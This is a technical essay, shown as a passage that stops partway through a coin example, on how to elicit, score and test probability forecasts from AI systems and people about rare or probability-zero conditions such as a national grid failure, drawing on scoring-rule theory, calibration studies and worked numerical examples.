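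Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes how the forecasting site pairs a question about what will happen if a condition is met with the same question if it isn't. In one pair, forecasters estimated the probability that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion if Bing's share of the search market passed 5%, and the probability if it didn't. The community's answers were 56% and 44%. Metaculus scores only the question whose condition comes true and in effect annuls the other. In its *Conditional Cup*, a tournament that ran from October 2023 to December 2024, forecasters answered both halves of about 60 such pairs.

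This arrangement works well when both conditions are fairly likely. It works much less well for a pair such as "if the US defaults on its debt by 2024" and "if it does not", which Metaculus also suggested. If a default has a 1% chance, improving the answer for no default is worth 99 times as much as making the same improvement to the answer for a default. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend it on the no-default question, even though a planner may have asked the pair to learn what would happen after a default.

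### Decision markets and full support

Researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to use forecasts to make decisions. In a decision market, which Robin Hanson proposed, experts place bets to forecast what would happen under each possible action. The decision-maker then takes the action with the best predicted outcome and cancels the bets on the others.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how paying for forecasts can reward lying when the forecasts determine the decision. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher forecast probability of making a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes the probability for solar is 1/3. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert reports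 honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely reports a probability of 0 for wind, the company chooses solar. The false forecast is never tested because the company doesn't invest in wind, and the expert expects a payment of 2/9.

A decision-maker can get honest forecasts about actions it may never take by choosing the action partly at random. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a market in which the decision-maker gives every action a positive probability, a requirement called full support, and divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If an action with a 1% chance is taken, its score is multiplied by 100. The larger score offsets the lower chance of being scored, so experts expect the same reward for accuracy on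 every action and gain nothing by steering the decision.

The same paper proves that strict incentives for honesty are impossible without full support:

1. Suppose that one action has probability zero, and that two experts disagree about its consequences but agree about everything else.
2. Nobody will observe the outcome of that action, so both experts expect the same score from any given report.
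3. If honesty were strictly best for both, the first expert would expect a higher score from the first expert's honest report than from the second's, and the second expert would expect the reverse.
4. This contradicts step 2.

The argument also applies to conditions that aren't actions, such as a grid failure that forecasters give probability zero. So no scoring rule can strictly reward honest reports conditional on a null event.

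To avoid random choices, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action that the decision-maker always takes. They prove that a score which never rewards a bad recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the action's expected value to the decision-maker. If the score also rewarded accurate probabilities for particular outcomes, the expert would prefer predictable actions to good ones. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to lead to one particular bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest expert gets 0.25 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

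*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) has several forecasters compete and reduces each one's score by the average score of the others. The forecasters then have no reason to steer the decision, and the decision-maker can always take the best action. But the incentive to be honest about actions not taken is weak, because honesty usually doesn't raise a forecaster's score, though it doesn't lower it. The paper also describes a stricter rule, under which the decision-maker takes an action that the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. This assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. For our planner, the stricter rule would mean blacking out the country whenever two AI systems disagreed about the hospitals.

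Choosing at random is no more acceptable, because the planner would have to cause a national grid failure with some positive probability to check a forecast. Hudson observes that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that very small probabilities would require enormous amounts of training data. Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's possible losses have no upper limit if the probability of some action can be arbitrarily close to zero. Waiting for the grid to fail by accident avoids the ethical problem but not the financial one. A severe enough catastrophe could also leave nobody to calculate the score or collect the penalty.

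### What training leaves undetermined

A version of the vanishing incentive arises in language models' initial training, before anyone asks them for a forecast. Training penalises the model on each token in the text using the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. It reduces the average penalty, called the loss. A prompt that makes up a billionth of the training text gets a billionth of the weight in that average. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after this prompt when the right figure is 0.3, the loss rises by only about 0.000000001. An error on a prompt that never occurs adds nothing to the loss.

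*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a very small language. Each sentence is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as "aabb". Every sentence therefore obeys two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in the training text, and that text does not determine what should follow it. A model can still obey the first rule by adding "bb".

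The researchers trained one model in the ordinary way, a second with additional helpful data, and a third with additional misleading data. All three reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test sentences, but they followed the first rule at very different rates on the impossible prompts. The ordinary model followed it 43.7% of the time, although its loss did not reward this. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the result to inductive biases, the tendencies of a model's design and training method to favour some patterns over others.

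The training text does not determine how a model answers a prompt that never appears in it, just as Rényi's product rule does not determine the probabilities given an event of probability zero. The model still gives some answer.

Reizinger and colleagues also consider prompts that are very rare but have positive probability. They prove, for a simplified kind of training text, that a model can come as close as we like to the lowest possible loss and still fail to learn a task from a long series of examples in its prompt. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles rare prompts.

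Later experiments have tested how models behave where the training loss doesn't determine their predictions. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) tested several model designs on similar artificial languages. It found that a model first learns the set of strings that obey one rule, then narrows it to those that obey every rule. This may explain why a model still follows the first rule when a prompt breaks the second, though the researchers warn that the effect may be hard to show in natural language. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models' predictions became similar faster and more reliably for common words than for rare ones.

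A model's answer about a grid failure isn't arbitrary. The training text contains engineering reports, accounts of smaller blackouts and novels about larger ones, so "suppose the whole grid fails" is a familiar kind of prompt, unlike "abaa". But the loss rewards a model for predicting what people write about such failures. Where no such failure has happened, no text records what the hospitals did, and the model can only extend patterns from other cases.

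Further training on forecasting questions doesn't fill the gap. AlphaBet's training, for example, averages its reward over questions that already have answers. A conditional question whose condition failed has no answer, so training of this kind would leave it out.

### What to score instead

If nobody can score the answer itself, a planner can score something else and hope that good performance carries over. The table compares four options.

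| Substitute | Standard of comparison | What it rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related conditions | Outcomes of events that do occur, such as regional blackouts | Accuracy about those events | The catastrophe may work differently |
| Simulated worlds | Frequencies over many runs of a simulator | Accuracy about the simulator | The simulator may be wrong |
| Expert panels | The panel's typical answer | Predicting the panel | The panel may share a mistake |
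| Inspectable reasoning | Facts and arguments that a reviewer can check | Arguments that pass review | The stated reasons may not have produced the number |

We can ask about a related condition that occurs more often. Suppose a regional blackout cuts off some hospital's mains power in one year out of five. If we ask how likely that hospital is to keep its power when this happens, the expected penalty for the false report from earlier is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, 200,000 times the expected penalty for a national failure. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. Experts forecast a proxy quantity that somebody will observe, so the decision-maker can choose an action without randomising.

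A planner can get more from this method by splitting the question with the product rule. Suppose that, given a national failure, the generators start with probability 0.95, they then run reliably for a week with probability 0.8, and fuel deliveries then keep up with probability 0.4. The probability of all three is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.3. Generator tests and local blackouts provide outcomes for scoring forecasts similar to the first two, but little evidence about fuel deliveries when filling stations across the whole country have no power. The fuel forecast therefore remains unscored, and because fuel delivery is where a national failure differs most from a local one, the planner should concentrate other checks there.

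A simulator can produce a rare condition as often as we want. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran simulated cities, strategy games and epidemics up to a certain point in *ForecastBench-Sim* and gave language models a written report on each. They replayed most of these worlds 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happened served as its true probability, so they could measure a forecast's squared error directly, without waiting for an outcome.

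The 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events in the simulated cities. On 940 questions, the true probabilities averaged 0.015, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. Answering 0.05 every time would have beaten all of them. In the strategy game, the researchers revealed one true fact about the future and repeated the question. When the fact mattered, models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. None did better than a baseline that ignored the fact and used frequencies from other games. The researchers chose the lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

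Lee and colleagues chose their rare-event questions by true probability, before drawing any outcome, because scoring forecasts of an extreme event only after it has happened rewards whoever overstated its probability. A planner who reviews forecasts of a grid failure only after a failure would make that mistake. Scoring only after a failure is fair, however, for forecasts of what follows from one.

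If a condition has a one-in-a-million chance, 1,000 replays have only about a 0.1% chance of including it even once. The planner must therefore start the simulation with the grid already down and decide how it failed, and that choice can change the answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecaster who expects more COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks, because governments require them when an outbreak is severe, not because masks do harm. Similarly, a real grid failure may be a sign of a storm that has also blocked the roads. A simulation that cuts the power on a calm day would make the hospitals look safer than they are.

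Some evidence suggests that forecasting errors in simulated worlds resemble those in the real one. A forecaster's 75th percentile is the level it gives a 25% chance of being exceeded, so outcomes should exceed it about a quarter of the time. In the strategy game, outcomes exceeded it 55.8% of the time over the longest period tested. For historical measles cases in the United States, forecast 20 weeks ahead, they exceeded it 82.3% of the time. Lee and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on simulations improves real forecasts.

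Reciprocal scoring, a method from Karger and colleagues, divides skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Scoring doesn't require an outcome, so the condition can be as rare as we like. In an experiment on questions that had answers, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded by a proper scoring rule, and both were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, forecasters estimated how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this study could show only how the method works in practice, because nobody can observe the true effects.

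The main danger is that forecasters agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all do careful research and say 500 million, but they could also all say zero, and then none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one member always works hard, and careful research leads everyone to the same number, the others can no longer win by saying zero. The method also discourages forecasters from using information they think the other group lacks.

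Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend this approach for long-range risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, but it may favour low estimates. In a tournament on such risks, the experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1.1%, while the worst put it at 32%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The first group may have understood the arguments better, but no outcome can yet show whether they were closer to the truth.

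The panel's composition matters even more for AI systems. Copies of one model tend to agree because they learned the same things, including the same mistakes. A planner should therefore compare an AI system's answer with those of a panel of human experts who have not seen it.

The planner can also ask the system to explain its number, then grade the explanation. *WorldReasoner* (2026) scores forecasting systems on whether they identified the key events and used good sources, separately from whether their forecasts were accurate. This kind of grading is useful for a grid failure because many of the explanation's claims are about the present. For example, if the system says that most hospitals store three days of fuel, someone can call hospitals to check.

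A good explanation may have little to do with the probability a system reports. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of forecasting systems, warns that a system can write coherent reasoning and then give a conclusion that doesn't follow from it, which is especially hard to notice before the outcome is known. One test is to change a fact and ask again in a separate chat. If the system attributes its answer of 0.3 to a fuel shortage, but still gives 0.3 when the prompt states that every hospital has fuel for a month, the shortage probably did not produce the number.

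## Testing calibration when there are few or no outcomes to count

Nobody can strictly reward accuracy in probabilities reported on a condition of probability zero, but a planner may still hope to measure that accuracy. Only cases in which the condition came true count, so the planner first needs to know how many such cases a test requires.

### How many cases a direct test needs

Suppose an AI system answers "0.3" to many conditional questions, and the condition comes true in n of them. If the system is calibrated and the cases are independent, the share of those n cases in which the outcome happens will lie within 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / n) of 0.3 about 95% of the time. For this margin to be 0.1, n must be 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1², or about 80.7, so the test requires 81 such cases. Halving the margin would require about four times as many.

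| Margin around 0.3 | Cases needed | Questions needed if the condition occurs once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 810,000 |
| 0.05 | 323 | 3.2 million |
| 0.01 | 8,068 | 81 million |

If one country's grid has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, collecting the 81 cases would take about 81 million years. If the condition has probability zero, the expected number of cases is zero however many questions the planner asks. Even ordinary conditional questions are scarce. Metaculus scored only about 60 questions in its *Conditional Cup*, too few to check a forecaster's probability of 0.3 to within 0.1 even if the forecaster had given that answer every time.

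Counting each hospital in a blackout as a separate case doesn't help much. Hospitals in the same blackout share weather, roads and fuel suppliers, so their outcomes are not independent. If the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.2, 100 hospitals provide about as much information as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or 4.8, independent cases.

Even a few outcomes can expose a large error. Systems X and Y, the two coherent systems described earlier, gave probabilities of 0.35 and 0.94 that the hospitals would keep their power in a national grid failure. If the grid failed once and the hospitals lost power, X would have given that outcome a probability of 0.65 and Y 0.06, so the evidence would favour X by almost 11 to 1. The planner would get this evidence too late to buy generators for that failure.

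### The law of large numbers for conditional probabilities

The law of large numbers is the usual link between probability and frequency, and Rényi's theory has a conditional version of it. In Csorgo's account, we repeat an experiment independently under fixed circumstances, and record each time whether the condition C happened and, if it did, whether A happened too. The conditional relative frequency is the number of trials with both A and C divided by the number with C. This ratio converges to P(A|C) with probability 1, provided that the probabilities of C on successive trials add up to infinity.

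When P(A|C) is positive, the proof runs as follows:

1. The number of trials with C, divided by its expected value, approaches 1.
2. The number of trials with both A and C, divided by its expected value, also approaches 1.
3. By the product rule, the second expected value is P(A|C) times the first. Dividing one count by the other therefore gives a ratio that approaches P(A|C).

The first two steps work only if the expected number of trials with C grows without limit, so the probabilities of C must add up to infinity, though they may shrink from trial to trial. If C has probability 1/n on the nth trial, the sum is infinite and the theorem applies, but it would take about 10³⁵ trials to collect 81 cases. If the probability is 1/n², the sum is only about 1.64, which is the average number of times C happens in an endless series. Csorgo remarks that it would be "meaningless" to speak of a limiting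 frequency in such a case.

For a null condition, every term in the sum is zero, so, with probability 1, C never happens and the ratio stays at 0/0.

The theorem can be applied to null conditions, but this doesn't produce a test. The theorem holds given some wider permitted condition D that covers the whole series, and in a Rényi space D may be null. Let D be "the grid fails in every trial". Given D, C happens every time, and the share of failures in which the hospitals keep their power converges to P(A|C). P(A|C) then has a clear meaning as a frequency in an imagined series of failures, but nobody can observe that series.

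Statisticians have better methods when they control the source of the data. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) cites work that uses importance sampling to estimate how often a language model produces harmful answers. This technique makes rare outcomes more common in the sample, then gives each one less weight to compensate. It works because a researcher can run the model as often as they like, which a planner cannot do with the country's grid.

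Exact readings, by contrast, fulfill conditions of probability zero all the time. A blackout that lasts 50.371 hours fulfills one, but no later blackout will last exactly as long, so the planner can pool such cases. If a system answered 0.3 for the exact durations of 81 different blackouts, the outcome should have happened in about three out of ten of them. This tests the answers as a group but does not show whether any one of them was right.

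### What no method can guarantee at an exact value

Could a cleverer method do better, and guarantee accuracy at each exact value? Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, study this question for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an outcome with a given probability, such as 95%. A simple method achieves this on average, whatever the distribution of the data:

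1. Fit any prediction rule to half of the data.
2. Use the rule to predict the other half, and list the sizes of its errors.
3. For a new case, extend the range on both sides of the prediction by an error near the top of the list. With 99 errors and a target of 95%, this is the 95th smallest.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the range contains the outcome at least 95% of the time. But this is an average over all cases, so the ranges could be wrong every time for a group that makes up 5% of cases, as long as they are always right for the rest.

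A stronger guarantee would require 95% coverage at almost every exact value of the input, such as the exact duration of a blackout. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, which says that any method with this guarantee for all distributions must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every value that has probability zero. The reason is roughly this:

1. Pick an exact value, such as 50 hours. There is an interval around it so narrow that the data almost certainly contain no blackout inside it.
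2. Imagine a world that differs only inside that interval, where hospitals need 1,000 times as much fuel. The data would almost certainly look the same, so the method would give the same range.
3. The guarantee must hold in that world too, so the range must usually include the larger amount. The same argument applies to any other amount.

We could ask instead for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. Ranges with 99.5% coverage easily achieve this. They miss at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss fell in one such group, they would miss at most 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions, provided no exact input value has a positive probability. For groups as small as one case in 10,000, the planner would need 99.9995% ranges, and the simple method above needs at least 199,999 errors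 on its list to give a finite range at that level.

The planner can get useful ranges again if they name a limited set of groups in advance and have enough data for each. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists other relaxations, including one that assumes the prediction errors follow a mixture of distributions.

The limit also applies to probabilities themselves. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers methods that give a range for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome at an exact input, where the range must contain the correct probability 95% of the time under any distribution. Barber's formula shows that if the correct probability is 0.3 everywhere, the ranges must have an average length of at least 1 − 0.05/0.6, or about 0.917 out of a possible 1, however much data the method uses.

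To see why, imagine a world where the exact circumstances of each blackout determine the outcome, in a pattern so irregular that it looks random. Each set of circumstances appears only once in the data, so nobody could tell this world from one where the probability is always 0.3. But the correct probabilities in it are all 0 or 1, so the ranges must usually extend to 0 or 1.

Judgements about an exact condition can still be useful despite these theorems. Barber and colleagues identify smoothness as the missing assumption, and an engineer has good reason to believe that generators don't suddenly behave differently at exactly 50 hours. The theorems show that the data can't justify this belief, so it has to come from knowledge of generators.

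### Calibration within groups

A system can easily be calibrated without being useful. If hospitals keep their power in 90% of all blackouts, a system that always answers 0.9 is calibrated, even if the share is much lower for large blackouts. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a chosen list. The groups may overlap, as "winter blackouts" and "blackouts in the north" do.

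Their algorithm starts with a set of predictions and looks for a group in which the outcomes don't match a stated probability. For example, hospitals in winter blackouts might keep their power only 70% of the time when the prediction is 90%. The algorithm moves those predictions towards the observed frequency and repeats the search until it finds no more mismatches.

The guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a minimum share of the population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that it can be met with a number of cases proportional to 1 / share^1.5. Lowering the minimum share from one in ten to one in 10,000 multiplies that number by about 32,000, and no finite number is sufficient for a share of zero.

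*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) found that halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many cases if the list of groups may grow as the standard gets stricter, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. The paper weights each group's error by the group's size. If a system answers 0.9 instead of 0.3 throughout a group that makes up one case in 10,000, the measured error is only 0.6 × 0.0001, or 0.00006. A system could therefore pass a strict test of multicalibration while being badly wrong about national grid failures, and a group with probability zero would add nothing to the error.

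### Rare conditions that have occurred

A planner can test a report indirectly when no direct test is possible, but must make an assumption to do so. The tests below are inferred from standard probability theory and illustrated with invented figures. They are not established procedures for AI reports.

The most direct substitute is to test the AI system on other unlikely events that did happen, such as dam failures, port closures and attacks on payment systems. The planner gives the system only what people knew before each event and asks what would follow if the event occurred. Suppose the system gives each of 90 such outcomes a probability of about 0.3, and 45 of them happened. The observed share is 0.5, which differs from 0.3 by about twice the margin of 0.1, so the system's probabilities were too low. The planner may suspect that 0.3 is too low for the hospitals as well.

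This assumes that the system's errors about a national grid failure resemble its errors about the other events. They may not, partly because the other events were in its training data. Xu and colleagues distinguish information absorbed in training from information that leaks into a test through the material supplied with the question. A system that has memorized how a dam failure ended will look well calibrated about dams. The planner should therefore use events that happened after the system's training data ended, which leaves far fewer cases.

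Pooling can also hide errors. Suppose the system answered 0.3 for each of 50 possible outcomes of infrastructure failures, of which 5 happened, and for each of 50 possible outcomes of financial crises, of which 25 happened. Overall, 30 of the 100 outcomes happened, so the system passes even though its answers about infrastructure are three times too high.

### Nested conditions

Another approach is to examine a series of conditions that shrink towards the target. Large blackouts are rarer than small ones, but some have occurred, so the planner can check whether outcomes change steadily with blackout size. Suppose records from many countries show the following.

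| Share of the country's customers cut off | Blackouts | Hospitals kept their power throughout | Frequency | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1% | 2,800 | 2,700 | 0.964 | 27 to 1 |
| At least 1% | 300 | 270 | 0.900 | 9 to 1 |
| At least 10% | 40 | 30 | 0.750 | 3 to 1 |
| 100% | 0 | – | – | – |

Each tenfold increase in the size of a failure divides the odds by three. If this continues, the odds that the hospitals keep their power in a national failure are 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5.

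The planner can compare the AI system's answers with the table. If the system gives about 0.96, 0.90 and 0.75 for the three conditions with data, it has passed the part of the test that can be checked against records. An answer of 0.94 for a national failure would still need an explanation, because it reverses the downward trend.

But this extrapolation is fragile. We could just as well assume that the probability of losing power, which rose from 0.10 to 0.25 in the last step, will grow by the same factor of 2.5 again. The hospitals would then keep power with probability 0.375. If the frequency of keeping power instead falls by another 0.15, the answer is 0.6. There are too few data to choose between these curves. The last frequency comes from only 40 blackouts, so the correct value could easily be anywhere between 0.62 and 0.88. Extending the change in odds from the second row to a value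 in that range gives an answer between 0.22 and 0.87.

That range assumes the smoothness that Barber and colleagues found missing, and more data would narrow the range without justifying the assumption. Neighbouring regions can send fuel and engineers during a regional blackout, but in a national one no neighbour has power, so the probability could drop suddenly to 0.05 with no sign of it in the first three rows. The answer may also depend on the choice of sequence, as it did for the circle on the sphere. A series of ever longer blackouts could lead to a different number from a series of ever wider ones.

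### Near misses

A near miss is an occasion when the condition almost happened, such as a storm that brought the grid close to collapse before engineers saved it. Near misses are more common than failures, and we can use them to test some of the steps that would follow a failure. If a system assigns probability 0.95 to generators starting, and they started on 47 of the 50 occasions when hospitals switched them on as a precaution, the records support its answer.

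Using near misses in place of real failures assumes that the two are alike in every way that affects the outcome. They often aren't, because whatever prevented the failure may also help the hospitals. Suppose that one dangerous storm in ten blocks the roads. Engineers save the grid in 90% of the dangerous storms that leave the roads open, but in only 20% of those that block them. Fuel reaches the hospitals with probability 0.9 when the roads are open and 0.1 when they are blocked.

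| | Near misses | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Share with blocked roads | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Probability that fuel arrives | 0.88 | 0.52 |

A planner who looked only at near misses would find that fuel arrived 88% of the time and would approve a report of 0.88, but the correct probability in a real failure is 0.52. More near misses would make the planner more confident in the wrong number. The planner can reduce the error by comparing near misses with failures under the same road conditions, but this corrects only for differences that somebody has thought of and recorded.

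### Extreme-value models

Statisticians have a theory for quantities larger than most of those in the records. For many kinds of data, once we choose a high enough threshold u, the amount by which a value exceeds it approximately follows a standard formula:

P(value above u + y | value above u) = (1 + k × y / s)^(−1/k).

Here s sets the scale, and a larger k gives a heavier tail, meaning that very large values are more common. When k is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/s).

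We can use this formula to answer some questions about rare conditions directly. Suppose hospitals store enough fuel for seven days and cannot get more. If a grid failure has already lasted three days, how likely is it to last more than seven? The records contain 30 failures that lasted more than one day, so we set u to one day. Suppose s is also one day.

| k | Expected number of the 30 lasting more than two days | P(more than seven days, given more than three) |
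|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 0.25 |

The three models predict almost the same number of failures lasting more than two days, but their answers to the planner's question differ by more than a factor of ten. Longer failures would help to distinguish the models, but the records lack them. A planner can still use the models to set a range. An answer of 0.6 from an AI system would imply a much heavier tail than any of the three models has, and should come with an explanation.

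The formula also assumes that the largest events come from the same process as the smaller ones. Crews can repair lines within days of an ordinary storm, but if a solar storm destroyed most of the large transformers, replacing them could take far longer. Records of ordinary storms contain no failures of that kind, so we can't use them to estimate how long replacement would take, whatever threshold we choose.

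### How well calibrated AI forecasters are

Recent studies have tested AI forecasters on questions whose outcomes became known. Most of these studies group forecasts with similar probabilities and report calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

Calibration varies with the subject. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions from forecasting sites, 25 in each of six subjects. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a calibration error of 0.09 in geopolitics and 0.26 in sports. Adding recent news to the prompt reduced its error from 0.20 to 0.14 in finance, but raised it from 0.09 to 0.16 in geopolitics and from 0.23 to 0.30 in technology. In one case, news stories led a model to mistake MATS, an academic programme, for the Mid-America Trucking Show.

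With only 25 questions, these figures are less informative than they look. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to five questions each would, by chance alone, have an average measured calibration error of about 0.15. The results for another model, GPT-4.1, also suggest a problem with the prompt's wording. It answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its stated number had always been the probability of "yes", and it had answered "yes" whenever that number was above 0.5 and "no" otherwise, its score could not have exceeded 0.34. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, and the model probably sometimes gave its confidence in "no".

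Lu (2025) used 464 questions from Metaculus in a larger study, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 overall, with 0.092 for health, 0.120 for politics and 0.189 for the environment. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so these differences do not measure calibration alone. Lu found fairly good calibration for forecasts below 10% but overconfidence about likely events.

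Good calibration below 10% is still far from what a planner needs for rare events. The below-10% group mixes forecasts of 5% with forecasts of 0.01%, and the larger ones dominate the result. A tester would need about 30,000 independent questions, with none of the events occurring, to show with 95% confidence that events given a probability of 0.0001 happen no more often than that. Lu's questions took 38 days on average to resolve, a timescale better suited to elections and price indices than to once-in-a-century disasters.

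*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, such as the number of cases in an epidemic. These models extended the growth more aggressively and raised the upper end of their predicted ranges without moving the lower end. The pattern appeared in simulated epidemics and in real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation, and knowledge of the subject did not reliably prevent it.

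Scoring forecasts against a single threshold, a common method, missed the problem. Suppose two models both correctly expect an epidemic to pass 1,000 cases, but one also gives a 10% chance to more than a million. A yes-or-no question about 1,000 cases gives them the same score, and only a score that covers the whole range penalises the second. On the same forecasts, the more capable models did better when the researchers scored a single threshold and worse when they included the upper tail. A planner who asks how long a grid failure might last should therefore test the system's forecasts across the whole range of durations, not only for "more than three days".

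### Whether corrections carry over

If a system's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, a planner can try to correct them. One standard method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that turns each stated probability into a corrected one. Another, isotonic regression, fits a series of steps that never go down. Both give the same correction to all questions with the same stated probability, whatever their subject.

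In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then applied the same corrections to 3,208 questions from another site, Kalshi. They also used both outcomes and human forecasts to train a small language model to make corrections after reading the question. The table gives the calibration errors for two models.

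| Correction | Qwen3-32B, original sites | Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | Qwen3-8B, original sites | Qwen3-8B, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.094 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.152 |
| Small language model | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.061 |

Both standard corrections helped on the original sites but made things worse on Kalshi. This can happen when similar forecasts have different errors on different sites. Suppose events that a system gives 0.3 happen 20% of the time on one site and 40% of the time on another. A correction fitted to the first site will lower 0.3 to 0.2, which doubles the error on the second from 0.1 to 0.2. Training the forecaster itself did not solve the problem either. A version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on forecasting questions had an error of 0.046 on the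 original sites and 0.159 on Kalshi.

The small language model did much better, perhaps because it could consider the subject of each question. But Kalshi's questions, like the others, are about events that people expect to be settled soon, and Dai and colleagues left out subjects such as sport and weather in both cases. A question about a national grid failure differs from all of these questions much more than the sites' questions differ from one another. Xu and colleagues still list calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question as future work. Before applying a correction to a report about the hospitals, a planner should at least test it on reports about the regional blackouts in the records, and drop it if it makes those reports worse.

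## Reporting the number and acting on it

A planner who receives "0.35" from an AI system cannot use it safely without knowing what the system supposed and how the answer has been tested, so the report should include both.

### What a usable report contains

Sentinel, a team of forecasters who track global risks, gave a good short report in autumn 2026, after a technician at a Siberian laboratory died of plague. The team put the chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months at 0.7%, with a range of 0.1% to 2.0%. Alexander (2026), in *Top Forecasters On The Plague*, quotes the team's reasons: nobody knew of further cases, the authorities had quickly isolated the technician's contacts, and antibiotics usually contain such outbreaks. The team also said that an antibiotic-resistant strain could make the estimate too low.

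A conditional report must also define the condition and state whether it has probability zero or is only rare. The following report is invented, and its figures come from layer 1 of the seven-scenario model.

| Item | Invented report |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Every major hospital has power for at least 160 of the 168 hours after the failure begins |
| Condition | The whole national grid loses supply for at least an hour during 2027, but most of its large transformers survive |
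| Kind of condition | Rare and unobserved, not null; probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 |
| Partition | None needed, because the condition has a positive probability |
| Answer | 0.35, with a range from 0.28 to 0.43 |
| Assumptions | The cause is a storm with probability 0.6 (range 0.4 to 0.8), and otherwise a cyberattack is three times as likely as an equipment fault. Hospitals keep their power with probability 0.2 after a storm, 0.5 after a cyberattack and 0.8 after a fault |
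| Checks passed | Coherent with answers to 12 related questions in separate chats; consistent with records of generator tests |
| Not tested | Fuel deliveries during a national failure |
| Source | Name and version of the AI system, date, full prompt |

The answer is a range because the probability that a storm is the cause is a range. If that probability is 0.8, the hospitals keep their power with probability 0.275, and if it is 0.4, they keep it with probability 0.425. A reader who disagrees about storms can see how much the disagreement changes the answer.

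For a condition of probability zero, such as "demand exactly equals capacity", the partition row would have to include the measured quantity and its unit, and the assumptions row would have to record who chose the conditional probabilities and why.

### When a range is more defensible than a number

Wheeler and Cozman show in *On the Imprecision of Full Conditional Probabilities* that when some events have probability zero, answers to an apparently complete set of questions can still leave a conditional probability unconstrained. This challenges the view, held by some Bayesians, that a probability is imprecise only because some necessary questions haven't been asked yet.

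In their example, someone tosses a fair coin that could also land on its edge, with probability zero, and then tosses a second coin of the same kind. Part of the second coin's edge is blue and the rest is amber. The blue part is two-thirds of the edge if the first coin landed heads, one-third if it landed tails, and half if it landed on its edge. We have all the probabilities that a modeller would normally supply, both for the first toss and for the second toss given the first. If exactly one coin landed on its edge, how likely is it that the first landed heads and the second landed on blue?

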